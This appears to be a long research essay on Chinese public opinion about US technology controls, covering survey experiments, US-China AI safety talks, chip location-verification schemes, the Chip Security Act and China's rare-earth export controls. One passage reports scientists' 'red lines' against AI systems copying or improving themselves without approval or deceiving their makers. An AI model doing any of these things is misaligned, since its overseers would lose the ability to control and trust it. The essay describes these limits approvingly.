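The political scientist Michael Masterson extended the research from territory to trade in his dissertation, *National Humiliation and International Conflict* (2020). He used more than 1.6 billion Chinese social media posts from 2009 to 2014. An assistant labelled a sample by hand, and Masterson used it to train software to classify the posts. Posts containing stories of national humiliation were more likely than others to support military force, territorial claims and trade barriers. When humiliation posts increased, posts calling for each of these policies also increased over the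 following days.

This pattern alone does not prove that one caused the other, since a clash at sea could set off both kinds of post. *Catching Fire* (Masterson 2024), a later study of the same data, found that when users posted about humiliation, their followers became more likely to write about it themselves and to support force and territorial claims. The posts end four years before the ZTE order, so they cannot show how people reacted to technology controls.

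Masterson also tested why humiliation might make people more aggressive. In a survey experiment and a laboratory experiment, he made participants feel humiliated and then measured how willing they were to choose conflict, which cost them real money in the laboratory. He concluded that humiliated people were less attentive to the downsides of conflict. He had also expected them to worry more about losing status in future, but the results did not support this. If the finding about downsides applies to sanctions, people who feel humiliated can be expected to favour retaliation even when it would hurt China.

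### A schoolbook passage and the Huawei sanctions

*The Power of History* (2023), by Yiqing Xu and Jiannan Zhao, comes closest to testing the effect of humiliation memory on opinions about technology sanctions. Xu and Zhao recruited 1,890 urban Chinese internet users, with quotas for gender, age, education and region. Each person read one of four texts and then answered questions about national identity, foreign policy and China's political system. Wu reproduced the main analysis under Xu's supervision and gives the size of each group.

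| Text | Readers | Effect on sense of national victimhood |
|---|---|---|
| Interior design (the comparison group) | 467 | – |
| Schoolbook passage presenting the Boxers as heroes | 470 | Up 0.13 standard deviations |
| Historians' balanced account of the Boxers | 493 | Not statistically significant |
| China's 2016 Olympic volleyball victory | 460 | Up, but not statistically significant |

An effect of 0.13 standard deviations is small, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People who had read the schoolbook passage were also more likely to think that foreign governments were trying to slow China's rise rather than protect legitimate interests. They wanted a harder line, especially in the trade dispute with the United States and over the sanctions on Huawei, according to *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*,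 a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

The passage about the Boxers does not mention chips or Huawei but still affected opinions about them, which is good evidence that the memory itself has some influence. The balanced account of the same rebellion, which included the Boxers' violence, had no significant effect on victimhood, which suggests that the way the history is told matters as well as the subject. The volleyball story also made readers slightly more suspicious and hawkish, although these effects were only marginally significant. Part of the reaction may therefore come from thinking about China as a nation, whether or not the story is about humiliation.

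All these effects were stronger among people without a college degree. For them, the schoolbook passage raised the sense of victimhood by 0.2 standard deviations, while among graduates none of the texts had a significant effect on foreign policy opinions. SCCEI expects a larger effect in the whole population than in the sample, because 41 per cent of the respondents had post-secondary education, compared with 7 per cent of Chinese people. The effect may be smaller among the officials and scientists who deal with chip controls, since most of them are graduates.

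The experiment is too small to rule out an effect on graduates. Only about 190 of them read each text, and by a rough calculation a test of that size would miss a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations about half the time. The graduates may also have known the story so well that reading it again changed nothing. Knight's doctoral students certainly had the Opium War in mind. Such an experiment measures the effect of one more reminder, which may be much smaller than the effect of years of schooling.

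History lessons can affect university students in some circumstances. In an experiment reported in *Contentious Histories and the Perception of Threat*, Chinese and American students read fictional schoolbook accounts of the Korean War. Their responses depended on whether the account seemed to come from a Chinese or an American textbook and on whether it was positive or negative. Like the events on Zhihu, this war took place after 1949, so it falls outside the century of humiliation.

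### What happens when the reminder is about sanctions

Other researchers have reminded people of the American measures without mentioning the history. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in which Chinese citizens who learned about American protectionism became less supportive of trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. Respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular, but their support for trade in general also fell. The researchers explain both reactions as reciprocity, in which people treat others, or the whole trading system, as others have treated them.

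The same researchers ran an experiment in Argentina to check whether the result held outside China, and it supported their findings. Argentines did not grow up with lessons about the Opium War, so people can evidently turn against trade after foreign protectionism without such lessons. Memory may also strengthen the reaction in China, but testing that would require comparing how strongly people reacted in the two countries.

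Another possible explanation is honour. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, examine cases in which a threat made the target more determined to resist, although it should have made resistance less attractive. They argue that states resist because giving in may damage their reputation or honour. On this account, a chip control could provoke China because it is an open attempt at coercion, and it could provoke a country with a less humiliating history for the same reason.

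Reminders of sanctions also appear to affect different people than the Boxer passage did. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, researchers reminded randomly chosen internet users either of US sanctions on Chinese technology companies or of competition with the United States in AI. Both reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. Men and college graduates were more likely to react this way, and the researchers think nationalism is probably why.

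Graduates responded to a reminder of current sanctions, but in Xu and Zhao's experiment they did not respond measurably to a story about past humiliations. The two studies measured different things, willingness to share data in one and hostility in the other, but the contrast suggests that educated people can react to sanctions out of nationalism without being reminded of past humiliations.

### Recent polls on the United States

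China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026) reports a survey of 2,506 people between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. Respondents expected the United States to treat China as an equal trading partner. Many gave a practical reason for this expectation, that a trade conflict would cost both countries too much, although the word "equal" could recall the unequal treaties. Respondents still supported retaliation against new tariffs or export sanctions, even if it damaged China's economy. Most favoured new tariffs on American products and limits on American access to the Chinese market.

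The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports milder attitudes. In its poll, 61 per cent wanted China to combine cooperation with containment in its dealings with Washington. Respondents saw the relationship as mainly economic, and disputes over tariffs and export controls had noticeably affected their view of the United States.

Such answers depend heavily on the question. Weiss reviewed five surveys from 1998 to 2016, including one of 5,445 internet users that she directed with Dafoe, and found that most respondents were willing to send troops to recover disputed islands. But she told Kelley (2019), in *How hawkish is the Chinese public?*, that support would fall by 20 per cent if the question mentioned a fight. Some people who support retaliation in a poll may likewise change their minds once they see how it harms them.

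### Memory, material interest or fear of the pollster

Chinese respondents may give hostile answers about American technology controls for three reasons. They may remember what foreigners did to China, they may be defending present interests such as jobs and profits, or they may privately disagree with the government and be afraid to tell a pollster. If a researcher changed the survey, the answers would change differently depending on which explanation is right.

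| Explanation | After a text about old humiliations | After learning what retaliation would cost them | When answers are truly anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | More hostile | Little change | Little change |
| Material interest | Little change | Less hostile | Little change |
| Fear of voicing dissent | More hostile, if the text hints at the expected answer | Little change | Less hostile |

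Xu and Zhao's result supports the memory explanation, as long as respondents did not just take the Boxer passage as a cue to give safe answers. According to Wu, they argue that frightened people would also have exaggerated their love of country, but the passage did not raise scores on that measure. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because people who already give the highest rating for love of country cannot score any higher.

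Other evidence suggests that fear distorts only some answers. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, thinks surveys probably exaggerate the very high support for the regime, but also finds evidence that citizens criticise economic and political conditions under Xi. CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* describes research by Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu that found an unexpectedly wide range of views on politics, the economy and nationalism. Many respondents were very patriotic, but very few supported war to achieve patriotic goals. Researchers would not find such variety if everyone were reciting the official position. Opinions on a current dispute with Washington may still be more sensitive than opinions on the economy.

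Material interest best explains the views of the Tsinghua students who valued the sanctions for raising their salaries. It is a weaker explanation for why some respondents in the China Focus poll said they would accept economic damage to retaliate. Masterson's finding that humiliated people care less about losses could explain their answer. But reciprocity and honour could also lead people to accept a loss, and respondents can tell a pollster they would make sacrifices without having to make them.

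The data show that fear is not the whole explanation, and that a story about humiliation can make some people more hostile to the Huawei sanctions. But we can't tell from them how much of the existing hostility comes from memory, because none of these studies separates the memory of events before 1949 from resentment of recent American actions, and Xu and Zhao did not vary the technology restriction itself.

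### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would vary the history and the restriction independently. One third of the respondents would read how the Qing lost the Opium War for lack of modern weapons, another third would read about the Belgrade bombing, and the rest would read about interior design. Half of each group would then learn that Washington had stopped a Chinese company from buying advanced chips, and the other half that a factory fire had made the chips unavailable. The economic loss would be the same, but only the first version would involve a hostile government.

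All participants would then say why they thought Washington controlled chip exports and whether China should retaliate at a stated cost to their own household. The main comparison is how much more the Opium War text raises hostility among people who read about the ban than among those who read about the fire. If it raises hostility equally in both groups, it makes people dislike foreigners in general and does not affect how they interpret the ban. If the Belgrade text has the same effect as the Opium War text, the century of humiliation has no special influence.

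The researchers would also need to measure opinions that people are afraid to state. In a "list experiment", half the respondents see three harmless statements and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "The United States has a fair security reason for limiting chip sales". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.7, about 30 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has stated an opinion on it. Comparing this share with the share who agree when asked directly would show how much people hide.

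The experiment would need about 1,860 people in each of its six groups, or more than 11,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations between a text's effect in the ban version and its effect in the fire version. Researchers who wanted to learn about policy would also recruit enough graduates to study them separately.

Researchers could test an AI risk proposal in the same way. All respondents would read the same plan for tracking advanced chips to prevent dangerous uses of AI, but half would be told it came from Washington and half that it came from the United Nations. A preference for the United Nations version would show distrust of the United States but not the reason for it. If reading about the Opium War widened that preference more than reading about the Belgrade embassy bombing did, memory of the Opium War would be part of the reason.

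## 2023 to 2025: the first American AI risk proposals, read beside the chip controls

The Chinese government had stated its preference for the United Nations well before anyone in Congress proposed tracking chips. On 18 October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The initiative supports UN discussions on a new international institution for AI and also contains a complaint about technology controls. Chinese officials repeated the complaint in 2024 talks with American officials on AI risk. In 2025 a Chinese regulator treated an American idea for tracking chips as a danger in itself.

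### Equal rights to develop AI

Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2023, would be familiar to a Western safety researcher. The ministry wants developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The ministry also calls for testing graded by level of risk, cooperation against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and prudence about military uses.

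One paragraph of the initiative says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. The ministry opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The paragraph names no country, but the United States is the obvious target. IBTimes reported that Washington had tightened its chip rules the day before the initiative came out. A text for a leaders' forum takes longer than a day to prepare, so the initiative was probably not a reply to those rules. But the original controls of October 2022 had already been in force for a year.

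The paragraph combines a demand for equal treatment with a trade complaint and does not refer to anything before 1949. "Equality and mutual benefit" is a stock phrase from the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India agreed on in 1954.

An agreement that froze AI development at its current level would leave American companies ahead, so China could object that it violated the principle of equal rights, even if it made AI safer. The ministry also wants AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms. That is hard to reconcile with keeping them from terrorists, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

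Two weeks later, despite its complaint, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of the most capable AI models, at an AI safety summit in Britain that the United States also attended.

### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials tried to keep chips off the agenda, telling reporters beforehand that the talks would cover risk and safety, that joint research was excluded and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024).

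The Chinese delegation raised the controls anyway, formally protesting against what CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) translates as American "restrictions and repression" in AI. Geopolitechs, a newsletter about Chinese technology policy, has "restrictions and pressure", and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) has "restrictions and suppression". "Repression", "pressure" and "suppression" all translate 打压, a word Xi had paired with "blockade" in his talk to scientists in September 2020.

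The White House (2024) reported that the Americans, for their part, had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Each government's summary gave its own complaint one sentence and dealt mostly with risk and governance, and both called the exchange constructive. The Chinese protest therefore did not prevent the discussion. Geopolitechs judged that the meeting produced very limited consensus and no material outcome, but the Americans had said in advance that they were not seeking one.

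The choice of delegates made it hard to avoid discussing chips. China's co-chair was Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. One of the two American co-chairs, Tarun Chhabra, was the White House's senior director for technology and national security. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, considered it impossible to separate AI talks completely from the rest of the US-China relationship (RSIS 2024).

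One agreement did follow in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require China to accept any limit on its computing power or the United States to relax any of its technology controls.

### Chinese scientists who took the danger seriously

Several prominent Chinese scientists described the danger more starkly than their government did. In May 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, who ran an AI institute at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation. It put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later Zeng also warned the UN Security Council about the risk of extinction.

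In March 2024 Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, met with Western researchers in Beijing. The participants agreed on "red lines" for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive their makers. They also recommended that governments register training runs (the computing jobs that create AI models) above a certain size.

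These scientists thus accepted that each government should monitor large-scale computing within its own borders. They cite the Cold War as a precedent, when scientific and governmental coordination helped avert a nuclear catastrophe. Their statement does not discuss export controls, but this does not mean that the Chinese signatories approved of them. A joint text needs everyone's consent, and the subject could easily have divided the group.

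At a meeting in Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who had moved to Tsinghua, regretted that relations between China and the United States were getting worse while the science advanced. She said this was harming joint work on risks. She treated the rivalry as an obstacle to managing a real danger, not as a reason to think that Americans had invented the danger.

### How a chip could prove where it is

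If an international agreement relied on each country to register training runs at home, a government could register some data centres and hide others. Some American researchers want to use the chips to check for hidden data centres. Anyone can copy software unnoticed, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from few manufacturers and need a lot of electricity. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

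Satellite positioning works badly inside a data centre, and a smuggler can fake the signal. Most proposals therefore check a chip's location by timing a message to it and back. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server times the reply. The random number stops anyone from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature identifies the chip.

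Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal must travel to the chip and back, so if a reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer. Slow or indirect cables also add delay, so an honest customer's chip may look too distant. Using several servers in different places reduces this problem.

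CSET estimates that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance is equivalent to roughly a third of a millisecond. That accuracy would usually be enough to identify the country, though not the building. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key and loads it into another device near the server, so the chip has to resist tampering.

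Inspectors checking an AI agreement would need to know what chips were doing as well as where they were. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips keep occasional records of the model they are training. Inspectors could compare these records with the developer's declaration. His scheme also relies on tracking who owns the chips, since a country could otherwise train a model on a secret stock. An agreement between equals would apply the same checks to chips in the United States.

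### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. His office's release, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, describes the bill as a way to keep advanced chips from "adversaries like Communist China". It presents chip tracking as a means of enforcing export controls, not of checking an AI agreement.

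The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on export-controlled chips, and on computers containing them, before they ship abroad. A licensed exporter would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. The secretary could keep a record of every such chip's location and user. The sponsors argued that better detection of smuggling could allow looser controls and larger shipments to foreign buyers.

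The bill's second stage gives China more reason for concern. Within a year, the commerce and defence departments would study further mechanisms, including ways to verify a chip's workload and "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The commerce secretary could then make any suitable mechanism compulsory within two years. Modifying a chip's functionality could mean slowing it down or disabling it, though the bill does not itself require an off switch.

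The mechanisms could also serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the secretary considers appropriate, which is far broader than catching smugglers. Other clauses would limit this power slightly by requiring the departments to examine whether each mechanism made chips easier to attack and to prioritize confidentiality when introducing it.

### Why the regulator summoned Nvidia

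Washington lifted its block on the H20, Nvidia's AI chip for the Chinese market, in mid-July 2025. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that makers of foreign chips and devices might have built in "backdoors" that let them switch on a camera or collect data. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems in sensitive positions, so the warning also supported the policy of replacing imports. Days later the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

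The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July. According to its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), Nvidia's chips had serious security problems, American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. The regulator ordered the company to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and hand over supporting documents.

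The regulator relied mostly on what Americans had said. Its statement describes no test of an H20 and no specific flaw that an engineer could look for. Congress had not passed the bill, and a company can master a technique without building it into a particular product. The statement also groups remote shutdown with tracking, although the bill would have required only tracking. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures did give Chinese officials some reason for suspicion.

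A summons can come before a formal security review, though it is not itself a penalty in Chinese law. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, and operators of critical infrastructure in China then had to stop buying its products. According to Geopolitechs, a review of Nvidia would become likely if Washington kept pushing location checks.

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. A spokesperson told AP that the company's chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025).

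### Lutnick's word "addicted"

Two weeks before the summons, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained on CNBC why the United States was letting the H20 chip back into China. He said it wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology, while keeping its best chips from them. People in China, who learn about the Opium War at school, could easily reply that foreigners were once again pushing an addictive product on their country.

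The documented Chinese reactions were about things other than opium. Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had also called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese doubts about the chip rose sharply after those comments and that the commerce ministry flatly denied having asked for the H20's return. Its account does not mention opium. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

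There is no good evidence that comparisons of the H20 to opium shaped the official response, though some Chinese internet users may well have made them, and one newsletter's account cannot rule that out. Lutnick's remark was offensive enough without the comparison, because he had told customers that the supplier wanted them dependent and was selling them inferior goods. That is close to what Chinese leaders mean by technology "controlled by others".

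### A safety tool or an off switch

A chip that reports its location could reassure two rivals that neither is breaking an agreement, but it could also help one disable the other's computers. Which it does depends on technical details and on who runs the system.

| Feature | More like a safety tool | More like an off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the chip accepts | Requests for its location | Commands that change how it runs |
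| Result of a missed reply | A question or an inspection | The chip slows down or stops |
| Who runs the servers | Both governments or a neutral body | An American company or agency |
| Built-in software (firmware) | Buyers can inspect it and refuse updates | Secret, and the maker can change it remotely |
| Information collected | The chip's identity and location | The user's data and programs |
| Chips covered | Those in both countries | Only those sold abroad |

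The Chip Security Act, as introduced, fits partly in each column of the table. Its first stage covers only location, but the United States alone would run the system and only exported chips would need it. The second stage could add features from the right-hand column.

Firmware is the hardest feature to settle. A chip that can only sign a number and return it cannot switch itself off, but its maker could add that ability later if the firmware can be updated remotely. A buyer can protect a chip against remote commands by cutting it off from outside networks, but a chip that needed regular permission to keep running would still stop when the permission expired. Nvidia's denial could therefore be true of the H20 in 2025 and still leave a Chinese buyer worried about later products.

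The company also argued against such devices in principle. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, so it had an obvious interest in this argument. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, also American, shares China's fear that built-in controls make chips less secure. It argues against even location verification alone, which it thinks could create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips.

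In the same post, Nvidia defends optional software that customers control. It has since moved partly away from that position. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses server data and message delays to work out whether chips are in authorised places. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

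### The bill in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the measure was "about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), a remark that would be useful to a Chinese critic.

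The committee weakened the technical requirement by giving the commerce secretary a year instead of 180 days and letting the secretary accept periodic inspections in place of signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler could move chips before a periodic inspection, and argues for random inspections like those at nuclear sites. A bill that relied on inspections would protect less against smuggling, but it would also be harder to describe as an off switch.

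The American chip industry association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In July 2026 senators planned to add the tracking bill and two others, on chips and chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology and to stop hobbling Chinese companies. Chow (2026) quotes the statement at length in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In the quoted passages, Liu mentions neither backdoors nor AI safety and treats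 the tracking bill as one more trade restriction.

The package gave Liu grounds for doing so. Another of its bills would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed, gave it on 3 December 2026, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it. Refusing that licence would have much the same effect as the remote shutdown the Chinese regulator had warned about.

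## 2025 and 2026: China's own chokeholds and the change in tone

China can also withhold goods that American companies need, and in 2025 it did so under rules that closely resembled the American ones. Xi Jinping had explained the strategy in *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development* (Xi, 2020), a speech to a party economic commission on 10 April 2020. He said China must be able to supply itself in fields that affect national security, and he wanted foreign production to depend more on China. He also called for "assassin's mace" technologies (杀手锏), named after a hidden weapon that decides a fight. His examples of Chinese strength were high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment.

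This dependence was meant to give China a "deterrent capability against foreigners who would artificially cut off supply", as translated in *Chained to China*, a report chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. The English version on CSIS's website makes it sound as if China would cut off supply, but the Chinese text says foreigners would.

In the same speech, which became public only that November, Xi also said that China must oppose the "weaponization" of supply chains. The two positions were consistent if China used its leverage only in reply to another country's cut-off. But a deterrent needs a credible threat, so China had to prepare to cut off supplies itself, the practice Xi was condemning.

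### The rare-earth controls of April and October 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. According to USCC, China processed 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and controls 90 per cent of the magnet supply.

China had used this position before. In 2010 it informally stopped rare-earth exports to Japan after two ships collided near disputed islands. The World Trade Organization later ruled against its export quotas, which smugglers had already been evading. The government then cut the number of producers from more than 100 to six by 2016, and in 2020 it passed an Export Control Law that gave future restrictions a firmer legal basis.

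In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and related materials, including magnets. On 9 October the Commerce Ministry added five more rare earths, the technology for processing them, and some battery materials. On the same day it extended its controls on the original seven to goods made abroad, in an order that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025).

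The notice applied to certain magnets, parts containing them, and the "target" materials used to coat surfaces, including in chipmaking. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export such an item if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology, or if the item had originally come from China. For example, a German company selling a $500 motor to an American carmaker would need Beijing's permission if the motor's listed Chinese rare earths were worth 50 cents.

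Each main element had an American counterpart:

| Subject | American rule | China's Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with controlled contents | "De minimis" rule: licence needed above a set share of American content | Licence needed at 0.1 per cent of value |
| Foreign goods made with the country's technology | Foreign direct product rule | Same principle, for rare-earth technology |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Covered if at least 50 per cent owned | Covered if at least 50 per cent owned |
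| Logic chips | 16 or 14 nanometres and below | 14 nanometres and below |
| Storage or memory chips | 128 layers or more | 256 layers or more |

The ministry would decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare-earth goods for making such chips, or for AI research with potential military uses. It would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users. China was especially quick to copy Washington's 50 per cent ownership rule, which was issued shortly before the October measures. USCC believes those measures were partly retaliation for it.

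Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) calls these China's first extraterritorial rules for foreign-made rare-earth goods. China had already used the underlying legal power in December 2024, when it tried to stop other countries from passing on certain Chinese minerals to the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that, unlike the American rules, the Chinese ones covered many commercial goods without reference to their national security applications. Chinese officials had made much the same complaint about Washington, accusing it of overstretching national security.

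The ministry's spokesperson called export controls on rare earths "an internationally common practice", because the materials have both civilian and military uses. The statement, translated in SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025), accuses some foreign organisations of passing Chinese rare earths to military users and presents China as a "responsible major country" meeting its duty to prevent weapons proliferation. The ministry did not describe its own rules as long-arm jurisdiction, and the statement does not mention American chip controls, bullying or past suffering.

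It is uncertain whether China could have enforced the rules. USCC expects Chinese-owned factories abroad to comply more readily than foreign companies, which might have to choose between Chinese and American law. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, took the threat seriously enough to lobby the Dutch and American governments for alternatives, according to a person familiar with the company, cited in Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths*.

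The part on foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths was due to start on 1 December 2025, but Xi and Trump met in South Korea before then, and China paused the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China never suspended the April licensing rules, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports, so it kept considerable leverage throughout the truce.

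### A study of 63 technologies China might withhold

In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily* listed technologies that foreigners could deny to China. On 19 March 2026 researchers from Chinese state science and engineering institutes published a paper on technologies that China could deny to others. It attracted little attention abroad until early June, when the *South China Morning Post* reported on it.

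Trivium China's *China is rethinking its industrial technology export controls* explains the three tests the researchers propose for restricting a technology: necessity, feasibility and impact. Necessity means that the technology is strategically important and that China leads the world in it. Feasibility means that the technology is mature enough to control and that buyers cannot easily get it elsewhere. Impact is the harm a restriction would do to China's own innovation, jobs and trade. The researchers openly modelled this procedure on American practice.

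The researchers combined existing technology lists with patent records and several rounds of expert review to find candidates. For advanced materials alone, they analysed more than 215,000 international patent records, using software to group similar patents and map the links between them. Patents are an imperfect guide because a company may patent an invention that never becomes a good product or keep its best methods secret. Peng Xianke, the paper's first author, said the final 63 came from both patent analysis and expert judgement, according to The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies*.

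The researchers sorted the technologies into three tiers: "urgent" candidates for restriction, "forward-looking" ones to watch, and a "reserve" not yet ready for controls. Record China's *Countering the U.S., Chinese Think Tank Publishes List of 63 Export-Controlled Technologies* (2026) lists satellite quantum communication, electromagnetic catapults, small AI computers, rare-earth recovery and high-strength steel for cars among those in the top tier. The lower tiers included space robots and a positioning technology for China's Beidou navigation satellites.

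The headline about a sanctions list overstates the research. Peng called the work "only an academic-level exploration", and the government has not adopted the framework. The trial was also incomplete because the researchers lacked the time and data to check whether foreign buyers could find substitutes or how much restrictions would hurt China. Both checks matter because a ban mostly hurts the seller if buyers can get the product elsewhere.

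Trivium China nevertheless expects the paper to inform high-level debate, arguing that such research would not appear unless the leadership wanted options. It also distinguishes the paper's subject from the rare-earth controls. The paper is about a catalogue of restricted civilian technologies that China has kept since 2001, mainly to protect its industries. The rare-earth controls belong to a separate system that Beijing uses for retaliation.

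In practice the two purposes can overlap. In 2020 China added content-recommendation algorithms to the catalogue shortly after Washington ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. CHOICE's *Export Controls* describes the change as at least partly an attempt to prevent the sale. A July 2025 revision of the catalogue, translated by CSET (2025), added several battery-making technologies.

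### How many of the 35 gaps have closed?

Nobody has published an authoritative count. In May 2025 the newsletter Baiguan estimated that China had broken foreign monopolies in 60 to 70 per cent of the 35 areas, which would be about 21 to 24 of them. Its examples were heavy-duty gas turbines and lidar, which one American firm had dominated in 2018.

Breaking a monopoly requires only that a Chinese supplier exist, which is a lower standard than closing a gap. The 2018 series included products that Chinese companies already made, but not well enough. Chips would have passed Baiguan's test even in 2018. The estimate is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the number of gaps that have closed.

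USCC's *Made in China 2025*, an evaluation of the industrial plan of that name, also finds that China met or exceeded many of its targets for market share, local sourcing and technology in ten fields. The commission often warns Congress about Chinese industrial strength, so it has some reason to emphasise China's successes, while Chinese engineers who want more funding have reason to play them down.

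The engineers still see serious weaknesses. In *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) list a shortage of domestic core components, a lag in advanced chip production and high-end software "controlled by others", and they still call advanced chips, core software and key equipment "neck-choking" links. Advanced lithography, the subject of the first article in 2018, is the most important remaining gap, because without it Chinese factories cannot easily catch up in advanced chips. Chip-design software also fits their description of a "neck-choking" link.

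Trade figures show dependencies that the newspaper did not list. In 2025 China still relied on the United States for more than 30 per cent of its imports in 158 strategic categories, including turbojets and aircraft parts, according to Caixin's *China's U.S. Import Dependence Is Narrowing Unevenly* (2026). The newspaper had listed aircraft engine housings but not the engines themselves, so China could close all 35 gaps and still be vulnerable to an American embargo.

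### Beijing's coolness towards Nvidia

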